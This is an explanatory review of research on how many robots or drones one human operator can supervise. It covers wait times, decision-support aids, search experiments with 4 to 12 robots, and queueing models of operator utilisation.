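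Later researchers also moved away from a single fixed number. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) presented a method for modelling how changes to the team and the system affect performance. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted the work on fan-out into a dynamic model for predicting workload.

### Unnoticed needs among four aircraft

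In the maze experiment, Crandall and Cummings counted the time robots waited in a queue together with the time they waited because the operator hadn't noticed they needed attention. Cummings and Mitchell separated the two in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each operator always had four aircraft, which flew themselves along planned routes. The operator normally had 30 seconds to arm and fire at each of the 19 targets, and also had to revise the plan when circumstances changed and answer a commander's questions.

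The 12 participants were students and military personnel. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. Each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. An event could be a new target, a new threat area or a failure that forced an aircraft to return to base. In the 13-event session, two or three events sometimes came within a minute.

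Cummings and Mitchell also compared four levels of decision support, with three participants using each:

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table of text |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a colour-coded timeline for the next 15 minutes |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them |
| Super-active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator intervened within 30 seconds |

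A wait began when an aircraft needed the operator, for instance because it had entered a threat area, and ended when the operator's action fixed the problem. If the operator was working on that aircraft, the researchers classed the time as waiting during the interaction. If the operator was busy with another aircraft and turned to this one soon after finishing, they classed it as queueing. They attributed the remaining waiting time to the operator not noticing that the aircraft needed attention.

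Needs the operator hadn't noticed accounted for an average of 264 seconds of waiting per session, compared with 82 seconds for interactions and 35 for queues. Unnoticed needs made up 63 percent of all waiting in the session with 7 events and 72 percent in the session with 13, but Mitchell and colleagues found that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase in the share from queues, from 5 to 11 percent, was statistically significant. Waiting from unnoticed needs ranged from 10 to 831 seconds across individual sessions.

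These figures may overstate how much the operators missed. Mouse clicks don't show what a person has noticed, so someone who had seen a problem but was still thinking about it could count as unaware. The researchers also added a fixed wait of 30 seconds for every missed target and 45 seconds for every missed damage check.

Unnoticed needs may not cause most of the waiting in other tasks either. In the maze with eight robots, about four were waiting at any moment, but the operator was between interactions only 7 percent of the time. Even if all eight robots had been waiting during those gaps, that would account for only about 14 percent of the total waiting, so at least 86 percent must have happened while the operator was busy with another robot. Faster interactions would therefore have been a good way to reduce waiting in the maze, and participants who found cities more quickly did tend to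 score higher. With the four aircraft, better warnings might have helped more than faster interactions.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy can shorten interactions and queues but cannot eliminate unnoticed needs, so the number of vehicles one person can supervise will always be limited. That is plausible, but their experiment supports it only indirectly, because it never varied the number of aircraft. In it, people left more needs unattended when more events occurred.

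Sessions with more unnoticed waiting had much lower scores, with a correlation of −0.894. The correlation with score was −0.593 for queueing and only −0.255 for waiting during interactions. Part of the link between waiting and score comes from how the sessions were scored. A missed target earned no points and added to the wait time, and an aircraft left in a threat area could lose points while its wait time grew.

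### What the fall in predicted capacity means

Cummings and Mitchell compared the two formulas at each level of decision support, using measurements from the harder session. Including wait time reduced the predicted number of aircraft by 36 to 67 percent. The reduction was smallest with super-active support.

Every participant had four aircraft throughout, so these percentages describe only the difference between two formulas. They are a poor guide to how many vehicles a person can handle, as the maze data show. Adding wait time lowers the prediction by 55 percent for six robots and 62 percent for eight, yet teams of six collected more objects than teams of two or four. A large reduction means that vehicles waited a long time compared with how long the operator spent on each. The operator would not necessarily have achieved more with a team smaller by the same percentage.

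### Why the "active" aid did worst

The "active" software was supposed to prevent overload by showing operators when several aircraft would need them at once. In the session with 7 events, scores did not differ significantly by level of support. In the session with 13 events, operators with the active software scored lowest and their aircraft spent the most time waiting.

The main problem was a button for requesting a later time at a target. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made at the last moment had no chance. Each request took five seconds to answer, and the operator couldn't make another during that time. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that people with the active aid made more requests than the others in the harder session. Some kept asking for the same delay until it was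 too late.

The software highlighted every busy period on the timeline, including those 10 to 15 minutes away, which were much less certain than those in the next five minutes. Under pressure, the participants treated them all as equally likely and tried to fix the whole schedule. But the software suggested fixes for one conflict at a time, and moving one target often caused a new conflict later. While the participants worked on these later conflicts, they overlooked aircraft that needed help immediately. Large queues then built up late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan coincided. The software increased the time aircraft spent waiting to be noticed and waiting in a queue, although it shortened the waits while a participant was dealing with them.

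The manual table did not highlight bottlenecks, and people using it pressed the delay button only when an aircraft was about to miss a target. In the harder session, their scores were not significantly different from the scores of people with passive or super-active support. They also kept looking back and forth between the table and the map, while people with the active or passive timeline often watched it so closely that they sent aircraft through threat areas.

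Super-active support had the best scores and the shortest waits, but the automation could attack a target that commanders had removed from the list unless the operator stopped it. Across all levels of support, participants wrongly destroyed one target in the easier session and seven in the harder one. More of these mistakes came with manual and super-active support than with the other two levels, but there were too few to compare reliably. Wait time would not capture these mistakes, because an aircraft can attack the wrong target without waiting for the operator.

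How overloaded operators divided their attention also mattered. In the harder session, one operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to control all four at once, left one aircraft circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. This operator eventually sent two aircraft home, but only after the mission had gone badly wrong. These are only two cases, but they suggest that an operator may do better by temporarily giving up some vehicles than by trying to control them all.

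Only three people used each level of support, so one unusually good or bad operator could change a group's average considerably and account for some of the apparent differences between the aids. The level of support had no statistically significant overall effect on unnoticed waiting, and its effect on scores was only marginal. The evidence about the number of events is stronger because all 12 people completed both sessions, which allowed each person's results to be compared across the two. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that the active aid's poor result may be specific to its design, and that more training could have reduced unnoticed waiting. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee later tested scheduling aids for operators of several aircraft in two experiments, with mixed results.

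## Search experiments with 4, 8 and 12 robots

Crandall and Cummings's participants controlled at most eight robots and looked up cities on a map instead of searching camera pictures. From 2008, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran more realistic search experiments with up to twelve robots. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) reported the first results. Total performance improved from four robots to eight, but got worse from eight to twelve. Performance per robot fell and workload rose with each increase.

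### Driving, watching and marking

The experiments used USARSim, a simulator of rescue robots that runs on a commercial game engine. In *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, Lewis and Sycara cite several studies in which the simulated robots behaved much like the real ones. The simulated building, taken from a 2006 robot rescue competition, was a maze-like hall with many rooms. Chairs, desks, cabinets and bricks blocked the way, and victims were spread evenly throughout.

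The operator's screen showed a small live picture from every robot, a larger picture from the selected robot and a map. The map started blank. As the robots moved, software combined their laser scans to fill in walls and open spaces. The scans were too coarse to show victims, so the operator had to find them in the camera pictures and mark them on the map.

To explore, the operator selected a robot by clicking its small picture and placed a series of waypoints for it on the map. The robot drove to each waypoint in turn and stopped at the last. While it was driving, the operator could direct another robot and scan the small pictures for anything that looked like a person. When a victim came into view, the operator stopped the robot, turned its camera for a better look if necessary, marked the victim on the map and went back to exploring. The robots had no software to plan routes or choose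 where to search next.

Chien, Wang and Lewis explain in *Effects of Spatial Ability on Multi-robot Control Tasks* why marking a victim was difficult. The operator first had to find the right robot on the map by its colour and number, then work out which way it was facing and match the camera view to the walls on the map. A victim on the left of the picture is north of a robot that faces east, but south of one that faces west. Some operators drove the robot a little by hand to see which way it moved. Operators also had to check that they hadn't already marked the same victim from another robot's camera. Much of this is context switching, which operators have to repeat each time they change robots. In two related experiments, most errors were duplicate marks or confusions of left with right or front with back. People who were better at imagining a scene from another position reported lower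 workload.

### Seven victims with eight robots, fewer than five with twelve

*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reports the most complete experiment. It had 45 paid participants in three groups of 15, and every participant worked with 4, 8 and 12 robots. One group explored and looked for victims, another only explored, and the third only looked for victims.

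The table gives the average number of victims found by the group that did the whole job. The totals come from *Asynchronous Displays for multi-UV Search Tasks*, in which Lewis, Wang and colleagues reused this group's results in a comparison of displays. They counted a victim as found if the operator's mark was within two metres of the victim's true position.

| Team size | Victims found | Victims per robot (calculated) | Change in total for each added robot (calculated) |
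|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.80 | 1.20 | – |
| 8 | 7.07 | 0.88 | +0.57 |
| 12 | 4.73 | 0.39 | −0.59 |

Operators found 47 percent more victims with eight robots than with four, but with twelve they found slightly fewer than with four. The area the robots covered was also greatest with eight, though Lewis and Sycara describe this peak as less sharp than the one for victims. In the maze experiment, by contrast, the number of objects collected only levelled off between six and eight robots.

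Operators do not seem to have given more commands when they had more robots. In the comparison of displays, team size had a statistically significant effect on everything Lewis and colleagues measured except the number of waypoints per mission. An operator who placed 60 waypoints in a session, for example, could give 15 to each of four robots or five to each of twelve. Eight robots still covered more ground than four, perhaps because operators sent them further with each command, as people had done with larger teams in the maze.

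The total fell, so the extra robots must have made the operator less effective with the others. With more pictures to watch, for example, the operator could more easily miss a victim before it passed out of view. A fixed supply of waypoints would explain only why the total stopped rising, since the extra robots would mostly stand still.

Marking error also grew with team size. The researchers measured it as a root-mean-square error: they squared the distance between each mark and the true position, averaged the squares and took the square root. This gives large errors more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 metres have an ordinary average of 2 metres but a root-mean-square of about 2.4 metres.

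Under the two-metre rule, an operator who spotted a victim but placed the mark three metres away got no credit, so poorer marking also lowers the number of victims "found". In an earlier experiment with four robots, the average count fell from 4.5 victims to 2.7 when the researchers reduced the allowed distance from 2 metres to 0.75. Some of the drop from 7.07 victims to 4.73 may therefore come from victims whom the operators saw but marked in the wrong place. For a rescue crew that has to dig, a misplaced mark may be little better than none, but a better map display could fix that problem without changing the number of robots.

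### Splitting the job in two

The other two groups each did only part of the job, which let the researchers find out which part was holding operators back. The explorers had the same robots and controls as the full-task group, but were told only to cover as much of the building as possible and did not have to look for victims. The searchers only had to watch the pictures, turn the cameras and mark victims while their robots drove along recorded routes.

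The reasoning was that exploring was the bottleneck if it got harder with team size at about the same rate as the whole job, while operators coped better with large teams when they only searched. The reverse result would have pointed to searching. If both tasks had got harder at the same rate, the experiment would have given no reason to automate one before the other.

This comparison only works if the searchers' robots passed through roughly the same parts of the building as everyone else's. Software that planned routes would have kept the robots moving continuously, and they would probably have covered more ground than robots under human direction. Routes recorded from the full-task group would have revealed where the victims were, because the robots had stopped wherever an operator had marked one. The researchers therefore picked a representative recording from the explorers for each team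 size. These robots paused at the ends of their routes but not beside victims. The searchers could stop any robot while they marked what they had seen.

The explorers covered about as much of the building as the full-task group, even though they never had to stop and mark victims, and their workload was similar. The searchers reported lower workload than the full-task group and found more victims. The practical gap was widest with twelve robots, when full-task operators found only half as many victims as the searchers (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010, *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*). The full-task operators averaged 4.73 victims, so the searchers must have found nine or ten.

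The searchers' robots followed routes that a person had made by hand, with the usual pauses, so the routes themselves gave the searchers little advantage. The full-task operators' cameras had probably passed many of the victims they failed to report, but these operators lacked the time to look that the searchers had. For the explorers, removing the search task freed up almost no capacity for exploring, because setting waypoints for twelve robots was already enough to fill an operator's time.

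Wang and colleagues conclude that navigation is the limiting factor and the best part of the job to automate, leaving people to identify the victims. Their evidence is good, but "navigation" covers several tasks. The searchers didn't have to decide where to go, choose which robot to direct next, place waypoints or free stuck robots. The experiment doesn't show which of these took the most attention, and automating only one of them might bring a much smaller benefit. All the searchers also followed the same recorded route for a given team size, so an unusually good or bad route would have affected the whole group. That could change the size of the gap but is unlikely to explain a twofold difference.

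Marking error also grew with team size for both the searchers and the full-task group, although the searchers were more accurate overall. Lewis and Sycara had reason to expect the searchers to mark less accurately, because people often lose track of a process once a machine takes over part of it. They treat marking accuracy as an indirect measure of situation awareness, since a person can't place a victim correctly without knowing where the robot is and which way its camera points. By that measure, the searchers, who did no driving, understood the situation better. Lewis and Sycara also raise another possible explanation, that the searchers had more time to study the map before placing each mark.

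### Live video and stored pictures

With live video, a victim can pass through one camera's view while the operator is busy with another robot. The same research group tried to remove this time pressure by replacing live video with stored panoramas. The operator chose waypoints as before, plus the range of angles to photograph at the last one. The robot stopped there and turned its camera, and the software joined the pictures into a panorama and put an icon on the map. The operator could open the panorama at any time and look around in it as if turning the real camera. The victims did not move, so the panoramas did not go out of date.

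In the first test, 21 participants controlled four robots with each display. They found about five victims with live video and four with panoramas. Switching between robots often was linked to better performance with live video but not with panoramas, which suggested that panoramas had removed the need to keep checking every camera. In *Potential scaling effects for asynchronous video in multirobot search*, Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2008) reasoned that four robots might be too easy a test. They thought panoramas might be more useful with twelve robots, because operators using live video had done much worse with twelve than with eight.

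The researchers gave a new group panoramas with 4, 8 and 12 robots and compared it with the full-task group from the subtask experiment, which had used live video. The two groups totaled 29 people. The panorama group found an average of 5.36 victims with four robots, 5.50 with eight and 4.71 with twelve. The live-video group averaged 4.80, 7.07 and 4.73.

The two groups' totals were almost identical with twelve robots, so the expected advantage did not appear. The totals differed most with eight robots, where the live video group's total peaked sharply and the panorama group's was barely higher than with four. Reported workload did not differ between the displays.

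This is roughly what one would expect if driving was the main constraint. Panoramas let operators search at their own pace, but they still had to send every robot to every stopping point, and they had the extra task of choosing the viewing angles. A robot produced a panorama only when the operator sent it somewhere. If larger teams were given about the same total number of waypoints, they probably produced about the same number of panoramas, so four more robots would have given the operator little more to look at. With live video, by contrast, each robot sent back pictures along its whole route.

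Accounts of this experiment disagree. In *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search*, Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2009) report that the two groups were equally successful at finding victims but that live-video users located them more accurately. A later review by Lewis and colleagues reports that live-video users found slightly more victims and that accuracy did not differ. The disagreement over the number found matters little, because any overall advantage came from the one peak at eight robots. The earlier account is more convincing on accuracy. Lewis and Sycara describe a substantial drop in the panorama group's count when the allowed distance between mark and victim shrank from 2 metres to 1.5, which means that many of its marks were off by more than 1.5 metres. Live-video users could drive up to a victim before judging the distance, while panorama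 users had to judge it from wherever the robot had stopped.

### Other studies of ground robots

Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 studies of one person working with several robots. They selected the studies from 658 records published since 2000, excluding military work, swarms with a common goal and systems with more than one operator. About half of the 35 studies varied the number of robots per person. Most concerned search and rescue, and nearly two-thirds used only ground robots.

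Workload rose with the number of robots in three studies of teams smaller than twelve. Trouvain and Wolf compared teams of 2, 4 and 8 in 2002, Humphrey and colleagues compared 6 and 9 in 2007, and Adams compared 1, 2 and 4 in 2009. Workload evidently starts to rise with the second robot or soon after, long before the total number of victims found began to fall in the Pittsburgh experiments. The three sets of results cannot be combined into a single curve because the tasks differed and Trouvain and Wolf did not use the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

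Humphrey and colleagues studied people using robots to deal with bombs. *A Novel User-Guided Interface for Robot Search* reports that the larger team in that study increased the operators' situation awareness as well as their workload. In the Pittsburgh experiments, operators with larger teams did worse at marking the map, which suggests that their awareness fell. Both can be true, because more robots give the operator more views of a site, which may improve knowledge of the whole, but leave less time to work out exactly where any one robot is. Humphrey and colleagues also measured awareness with a standard test, whereas the Pittsburgh researchers inferred it from marks on a map.

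Of the 22 studies in the review that measured workload, 18 used NASA-TLX. Far fewer looked for the point at which adding another robot stops helping. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski cite the Pittsburgh experiments for a fan-out of nine, although no one in those experiments worked with nine robots. They cite Crandall and Cummings's maze study for a plateau at six. The two numbers don't conflict, because fan-out and plateau are different measures.

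### How firm is the limit of 8 to 12 robots?

The 2008 and 2009 papers both describe their results as consistent with earlier evidence for "a limit of between 8-12 robots for direct human control", but the experiments support a weaker claim.

The experiments tested only three team sizes. If the total has a single peak, measurements at 4, 8 and 12 place the best team somewhere from five robots to eleven. Eight would be too many if six robots might have found 7.5 victims, and too few if ten might have found eight. A parabola through the three averages peaks almost exactly at eight, but only because the totals for four and twelve robots are nearly equal, and there is no reason to think the real curve is a parabola. Testing six and ten robots would have narrowed the range considerably.

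The upper end of the claimed range also looks too high. An operator with twelve robots found no more victims than one with four, and had a higher workload. The researchers themselves describe operators who set waypoints for twelve robots as "at or over their limits" in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009).

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis argue that performance per robot declines smoothly as the team grows, instead of dropping suddenly at the fan-out figure. They cite the Pittsburgh results and those of Humphrey and colleagues as evidence. One reason for a smooth decline is that operators with time to spare can give a robot extra attention, then leave it for longer when things get busy. The idea is plausible, but each study tested only two or three team sizes, which is too few to establish the shape of the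 decline. In the Pittsburgh data, victims per robot fell by 0.32 between four and eight robots and by 0.49 between eight and twelve. That could be a gradual decline that steepens, or a sudden drop at nine or ten robots.

The evidence is narrower than the number of publications suggests. The 2024 review lists four papers with 4, 8 and 12 robots separately. At least two of these share the same 15 full-task operators, because the comparison of displays reused them, and the 2008 and 2010 papers appear to include them too. The panorama group is the only clearly independent check on the curve. Its results confirmed that twelve robots were too many, but its totals for four and eight robots differed by only 0.14 victims. With that display, four robots would have been nearly as productive as eight and much cheaper.

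Even a precise peak would apply only to robots that, like these, depend on the operator for each new destination. Wang and colleagues note that operators in various studies have managed anywhere from 3 to 12 robots, depending on the task and how much the robots did by themselves. The same laboratories later had two people supervise 24 robots that planned their own paths. In the subtask experiment, searchers coped with twelve cameras when they didn't have to drive the robots. Twelve robots were too many for the full-task operators largely because they had to place waypoints for each one.

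## Separating the number of vehicles from the rate of events

The Pittsburgh results can't show how much of the harm from twelve robots came from the extra cameras and how much from the extra requests for waypoints. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), which concerns pilots who supervise delivery drones, argues that other features of the work probably predict performance better than the number of aircraft per person, which many organisations treat as the key figure. The event rate is one obvious candidate.

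### The operator as a server

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the operator like a clerk at a counter. Events arrive, wait their turn and take some time to deal with. Utilisation is the share of time the operator is busy with them:

utilisation = number of vehicles × events per vehicle per minute × minutes per event

Suppose each of 8 vehicles produces one event every 10 minutes, and each event takes the operator 30 seconds. Utilisation is then 8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the operator is busy 40 percent of the time. Doubling the number of vehicles to 16 has the same effect on utilisation as doubling each vehicle's event rate to one every 5 minutes, since either change raises it to 0.8.

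Adding vehicles doesn't always add events, though. Suppose the 8 vehicles are drones patrolling a stretch of coast, and the operator has to identify 48 boats an hour. If 8 drones already spot every boat, 16 drones will share the same 48. Each drone then produces half as many events, and utilisation stays at 0.4.

Whether the number of events grows with the number of vehicles depends on what causes the events. In *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme (2009) separates events that vehicles generate, such as a picture that a person must interpret, from events in the environment, such as a change in the weather. Adding vehicles usually increases the number of pictures but not the number of weather changes. Each weather change may still take longer to handle, for example if a storm forces the operator to reroute sixteen aircraft instead of eight.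 Nehme's third category is work that operators create for themselves, for instance by changing a route that was already good enough.

Utilisation alone doesn't say how long a vehicle waits. The simplest queue with random arrivals assumes that events arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the time each one takes varies randomly in a particular way (an exponential distribution), and that the operator takes them in order of arrival. The average wait before the operator starts on an event is then:

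average queue wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × average time per event

At a utilisation of 0.4, this gives 0.4 / 0.6 × 30 = 20 seconds. At 0.8, it gives 0.8 / 0.2 × 30 = 120 seconds. Doubling the demand makes the wait six times as long. Random events come in bunches, and an operator who is busy 80 percent of the time has little spare time to clear one bunch before the next arrives.

The wait also depends on how much events vary in length, because one very long event can hold up several short ones behind it. If every event took exactly 30 seconds, the average waits would be half as long, at 10 and 60 seconds, with the same utilisation. Nehme's simulations also predicted that teams would wait longer when the time needed per task varied by more than 40 percent. A mixed team may therefore be harder to run than a uniform one that keeps the operator just as busy.

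Some events can't wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers remote supervisors who watch over automated cars as they join a road from on-ramps. A car that finds every supervisor busy goes unsupervised. The formula for the share of such cars uses the total rate of requests from all the ramps, the average time per request and the number of supervisors, but not the size of the fleet. If requests take up 0.4 of one supervisor's time, 29 percent of cars will find that supervisor busy. If two supervisors share twice as many requests, 15 percent of cars will find both busy.

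### A waiting vehicle makes no new requests

The formula for the queue wait assumes that events keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. With 32 vehicles in the first example, utilisation would be 1.6, which is impossible, and the queue would grow without end. In real fleets, events arrive more slowly as more vehicles wait. For example, a drone that is circling while it waits for instructions can't reach the next target where it would need the operator's help.

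In Nehme's simulation, a vehicle joins the operator's queue when it has a picture ready. After the operator examines the picture, the vehicle goes to an "imaginary server", which represents the journey to its next target, and only then can it rejoin the queue with another picture. Each vehicle therefore contributes at most one event of this type at a time.

The next table gives calculated figures for the simplest queue of this kind. Each vehicle works alone for an average of 10 minutes after the operator has dealt with it, and each event still takes an average of 30 seconds.

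| Vehicles | Operator's utilisation | Average queue wait | Vehicles working | Vehicles waiting in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37% | 13 seconds | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 71% | 48 seconds | 14.2 | 1.1 |
| 21 | 87% | 95 seconds | 17.4 | 2.8 |
| 32 | Almost 100% | 333 seconds | 19.9 | 11.1 |

With 16 vehicles, the average wait is 48 seconds rather than 120, because the fleet makes fewer requests when some vehicles are waiting. Those vehicles do nothing in the meantime. Going from 16 vehicles to 32 adds about six working vehicles and ten waiting ones. No fleet could have more than 20 vehicles working on average, because the operator can send only two a minute back to work and each then works for 10 minutes.

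The basic fan-out equation gives a limit of 21 for these vehicles (10 minutes divided by 30 seconds, plus 1). If requests came at regular intervals, 21 vehicles would keep the operator fully busy and none would wait. With random requests, nearly three vehicles are waiting on average, even though the operator is idle 13 percent of the time.

Utilisation is therefore a poor guide to how badly overloaded an operator is. It can't exceed 100 percent, and Nehme's simulated operators approached that limit as the number of vehicles increased. In this example, an operator with 60 vehicles would look no busier than one with 32, but would have about 39 vehicles in the queue instead of 11. The maze experiment showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. An operator with eight robots was only slightly busier than one with four, but had about three times as many robots waiting.

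Some events are not limited in this way. New threat areas keep appearing on Nehme's map whether or not the operator has dealt with earlier ones. A single vehicle can also have different types of events waiting at once.

### More events with the same number of aircraft

To separate the two variables, an experimenter has to change one while holding the other fixed. Holding the number of vehicles fixed is easier. In the MIT experiment described earlier, each operator always controlled four aircraft, and the aircraft spent more time waiting when more events required a change of plan.

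Another experiment also gave each operator four simulated aircraft. The operators, 101 students, counted symbols on aerial images and checked whether software had marked hostile tanks correctly. These two main jobs came equally often in every hour-long session. The researchers varied only the secondary tasks, such as identifying aircraft and looking up information, so that some students had 6 tasks a minute and others had 14.

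Average accuracy on the main jobs was 80.9 percent at the lower rate and 77.1 percent at the higher one. The average number of items that students never opened rose from 3.9 to 8.4, and workload on Raw TLX rose from 46 to 57. The higher event rate therefore did harm even though the number of aircraft stayed the same. Students at the higher rate faced more than twice as many tasks and mostly kept up their accuracy on the ones they opened, but the clearest harm was that they left more unopened. The higher rate may have helped engagement, which rose slightly over the hour but fell at the lower rate, though this difference just missed statistical significance.

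### Changing speed as well as number

A 2007 experiment came closer to testing the utilisation formula. Operators supervised simulated combat aircraft attacking enemy air defences. The researcher varied the number of aircraft, their airspeed and the difficulty of the attacks, some of which needed several aircraft to engage one target. All three affected performance and workload. For each type of mission, the researcher then estimated a "redline", the number of aircraft beyond which the score stopped rising.

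| Attacks | Airspeed | Estimated redline |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 900 knots | About 12 aircraft |
| Simple | 1,500 knots | About 8 aircraft |
| Complex | 900 knots | About 8 aircraft |

A faster aircraft reaches its targets sooner, so it should need the operator more often. If the event rate per aircraft is proportional to speed and the operator can handle only a fixed number of events per minute, a limit of 12 aircraft at 900 knots implies a limit of 12 × 900 / 1,500 = 7.2 at 1,500 knots, which is close to the estimate of about 8. By the same reasoning, the drop from 12 to 8 with complex attacks would follow if each attack took the operator about 50 percent longer.

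This is good evidence that an apparent limit on the number of aircraft can be a limit on work per minute. Higher speed also leaves less time to respond to each event, so the test doesn't isolate the rate of work. The redlines are points on fitted lines, so a difference of one aircraft means little. Still, no single "maximum number of aircraft" could describe all three missions, even though the operators had the same role in each.

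### More vehicles, with an unknown number of events

Other experiments deliberately varied only the number of vehicles, and the event rate may have changed with it. In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) had 24 cadets at the US Air Force Academy supervise three and five simulated aircraft for eight minutes each. The aircraft flew themselves. The cadets had five tasks, in this order of priority: identify unknown aircraft, accept or reject new routes that the computer suggested, mark enemy tanks in pictures, respond to a warning light by copying a number, and remember the symbols on the map.

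| Measure | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly marked | 92% | 92% |
| Warning lights handled correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Time to deal with a suggested route | 6.1 seconds | 7.7 seconds |
| Time to respond to an unknown aircraft | 8.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Workload rating | 4.2 | 7.0 |

All the differences except the one for tanks were statistically significant. The warning light had a 10-second deadline and a low priority, so a busy cadet could easily miss it. Pictures of tanks waited in a list, which probably allowed the cadets to catch up. An experimenter who measured only the tanks would have concluded that five aircraft were as easy to supervise as three.

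Nelson and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of aircraft, but they don't report how many pictures, suggested routes or unknown aircraft appeared in each condition. Five aircraft would naturally take more pictures and need more new routes than three. If they did, the event rate rose by up to two-thirds, which may be enough to explain the cadets' slower responses. An earlier study with the same simulator compared two and four aircraft and found no significant difference unless another variable also changed.

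### Eight, twelve and sixteen missiles

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile whose controllers can send it to a new target during flight. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a simulator in which 42 Navy personnel supervised these missiles. They had a map and timeline on one screen and a table for comparing retargeting options on the other. When an urgent target appeared, they had to decide which missile to redirect. They also answered questions by text message, such as how many targets had been destroyed, and their response time was a measure of workload.

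Participants controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Measured workload rose with the number of missiles and the complexity of the scenario. Performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles on three measures. Cummings reported in 2004 that situation awareness did not differ significantly between levels of workload, but a later analysis found that it was significantly worse with 16 missiles.

Extra missiles could have raised the load here even if urgent targets had appeared at the same rate. A controller with 16 missiles has twice as many candidates to compare as a controller with 8, unless the software narrows them down. Comparing more candidates increases the minutes per event in the utilisation formula.

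Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, ran a similar test, also with 8, 12 and 16 missiles, on 42 students at the University of Virginia. Some had a table that set out the retargeting options and others did not. The table helped, but the results did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. There may still be an effect, but the decline at 16 missiles in the other test should not be treated as a property of missile control in general.

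### The 70 percent rule

Designers often use a rule of thumb that performance drops once an operator is busy more than 70 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell repeat this rule, citing several earlier studies. The Navy missile test also supported the 70 percent threshold and led to the suggestion that the threshold could help with staffing decisions for other systems.

Some decline in performance is inevitable even for an operator who never tires or makes mistakes, because vehicles wait longer as the operator gets busier. In the simplest queue with 30-second events, the average wait is 45 seconds at 60 percent utilisation, 70 seconds at 70 percent, 120 seconds at 80 percent and 270 seconds at 90 percent. The wait rises faster as utilisation increases, with no sudden change at 70 percent. The acceptable level of utilisation depends on how much harm a wait does. An operator could be busy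 80 percent of the time when supervising patrol drones that can circle for two minutes without harm, but not when supervising aircraft that have just entered a threat area.

Nehme tested whether people themselves respond more slowly when they are busy. Participants supervised a team of simulated vehicles for 10 minutes, and their most important job was to steer vehicles around new threat areas. Nehme divided each session into four equal periods, calculated how busy each participant was in each period, and compared this with how long they took to react when a threat area blocked a vehicle's path.

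Reactions were significantly slower at 80–90 percent utilisation than at 60–70 percent in all three types of team. At 70–80 percent, they were significantly slower only in the team of identical vehicles. Scores across all the teams were lower at 70–80 percent than at 60–70 percent, and fell again at 80–90 percent. The results are consistent with a decline in performance that starts around 70 percent and becomes clear above 80 percent.

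These results don't prove that being busy caused the decline, because Nehme did not assign people to a level of utilisation. A participant who was slow at the task would have spent longer on each event, and so been busier, and would probably also have scored lower. An experiment that set the event rate for each person would be a stronger test.

The maze experiment is a clear exception to the rule if the measure is total performance. Operators were already busy more than 70 percent of the time with two robots, but the number of objects collected kept rising until they had six robots and were busy 90 percent of the time.

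One reason is that operators partly choose how busy to be. The people who micromanaged two robots in the maze were doing optional work. In another experiment, researchers gave operators of a mixed team of vehicles very little to do. The operators tended to stay busy for a similar share of the time whatever the task load, well above what the tasks required, and their performance did not necessarily suffer. An operator who is busy 75 percent of the time has more spare capacity if that work is optional than if it is compulsory.

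Utilisation also depends on what counts as busy. Cummings and Mitchell's definition includes perceiving and thinking as well as acting, but experimenters usually have to work from mouse clicks. The same 70 percent could therefore represent very different amounts of effort in two studies. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it doesn't separate the different kinds of interaction. It is useful as an early warning in design, since a system that needs 80 percent of the operator's time on an average day will overload the operator on a bad one. It can't replace a test of how long vehicles wait and what goes wrong while they do.

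### Simulating an operator who gets worse under load

A basic queue model assumes that the operator works equally well at 30 percent and 95 percent utilisation. Nehme's simulation instead tracks how busy the operator has recently been and adds a delay before an event joins the queue, to represent the time the operator takes to notice it. The delay is shortest at moderate utilisation and increases as utilisation gets lower or higher, on the theory that people miss things when they are bored or overloaded.

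Nehme compared three versions of the simulation with an experiment in which operators controlled two, four, six or eight vehicles. With no added delay, the simulation overestimated both scores and utilisation for the three larger teams. Adding delay along a simple U-shaped curve improved the match slightly. The version that matched best had no delay between 30 and 70 percent utilisation and steep penalties outside that range. But Nehme chose the size of the penalties to fit these same results, so the good match is weak evidence that 70 percent is a real boundary.

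The evidence for slow reactions is stronger at the high end of the curve than at the low end. Reactions were slow at high utilisation in all three types of team. At 30–40 percent utilisation, they were slower than at moderate levels in one type of team and faster in another. The sessions lasted only 10 minutes and kept people fairly busy, so they were a poor test of boredom.

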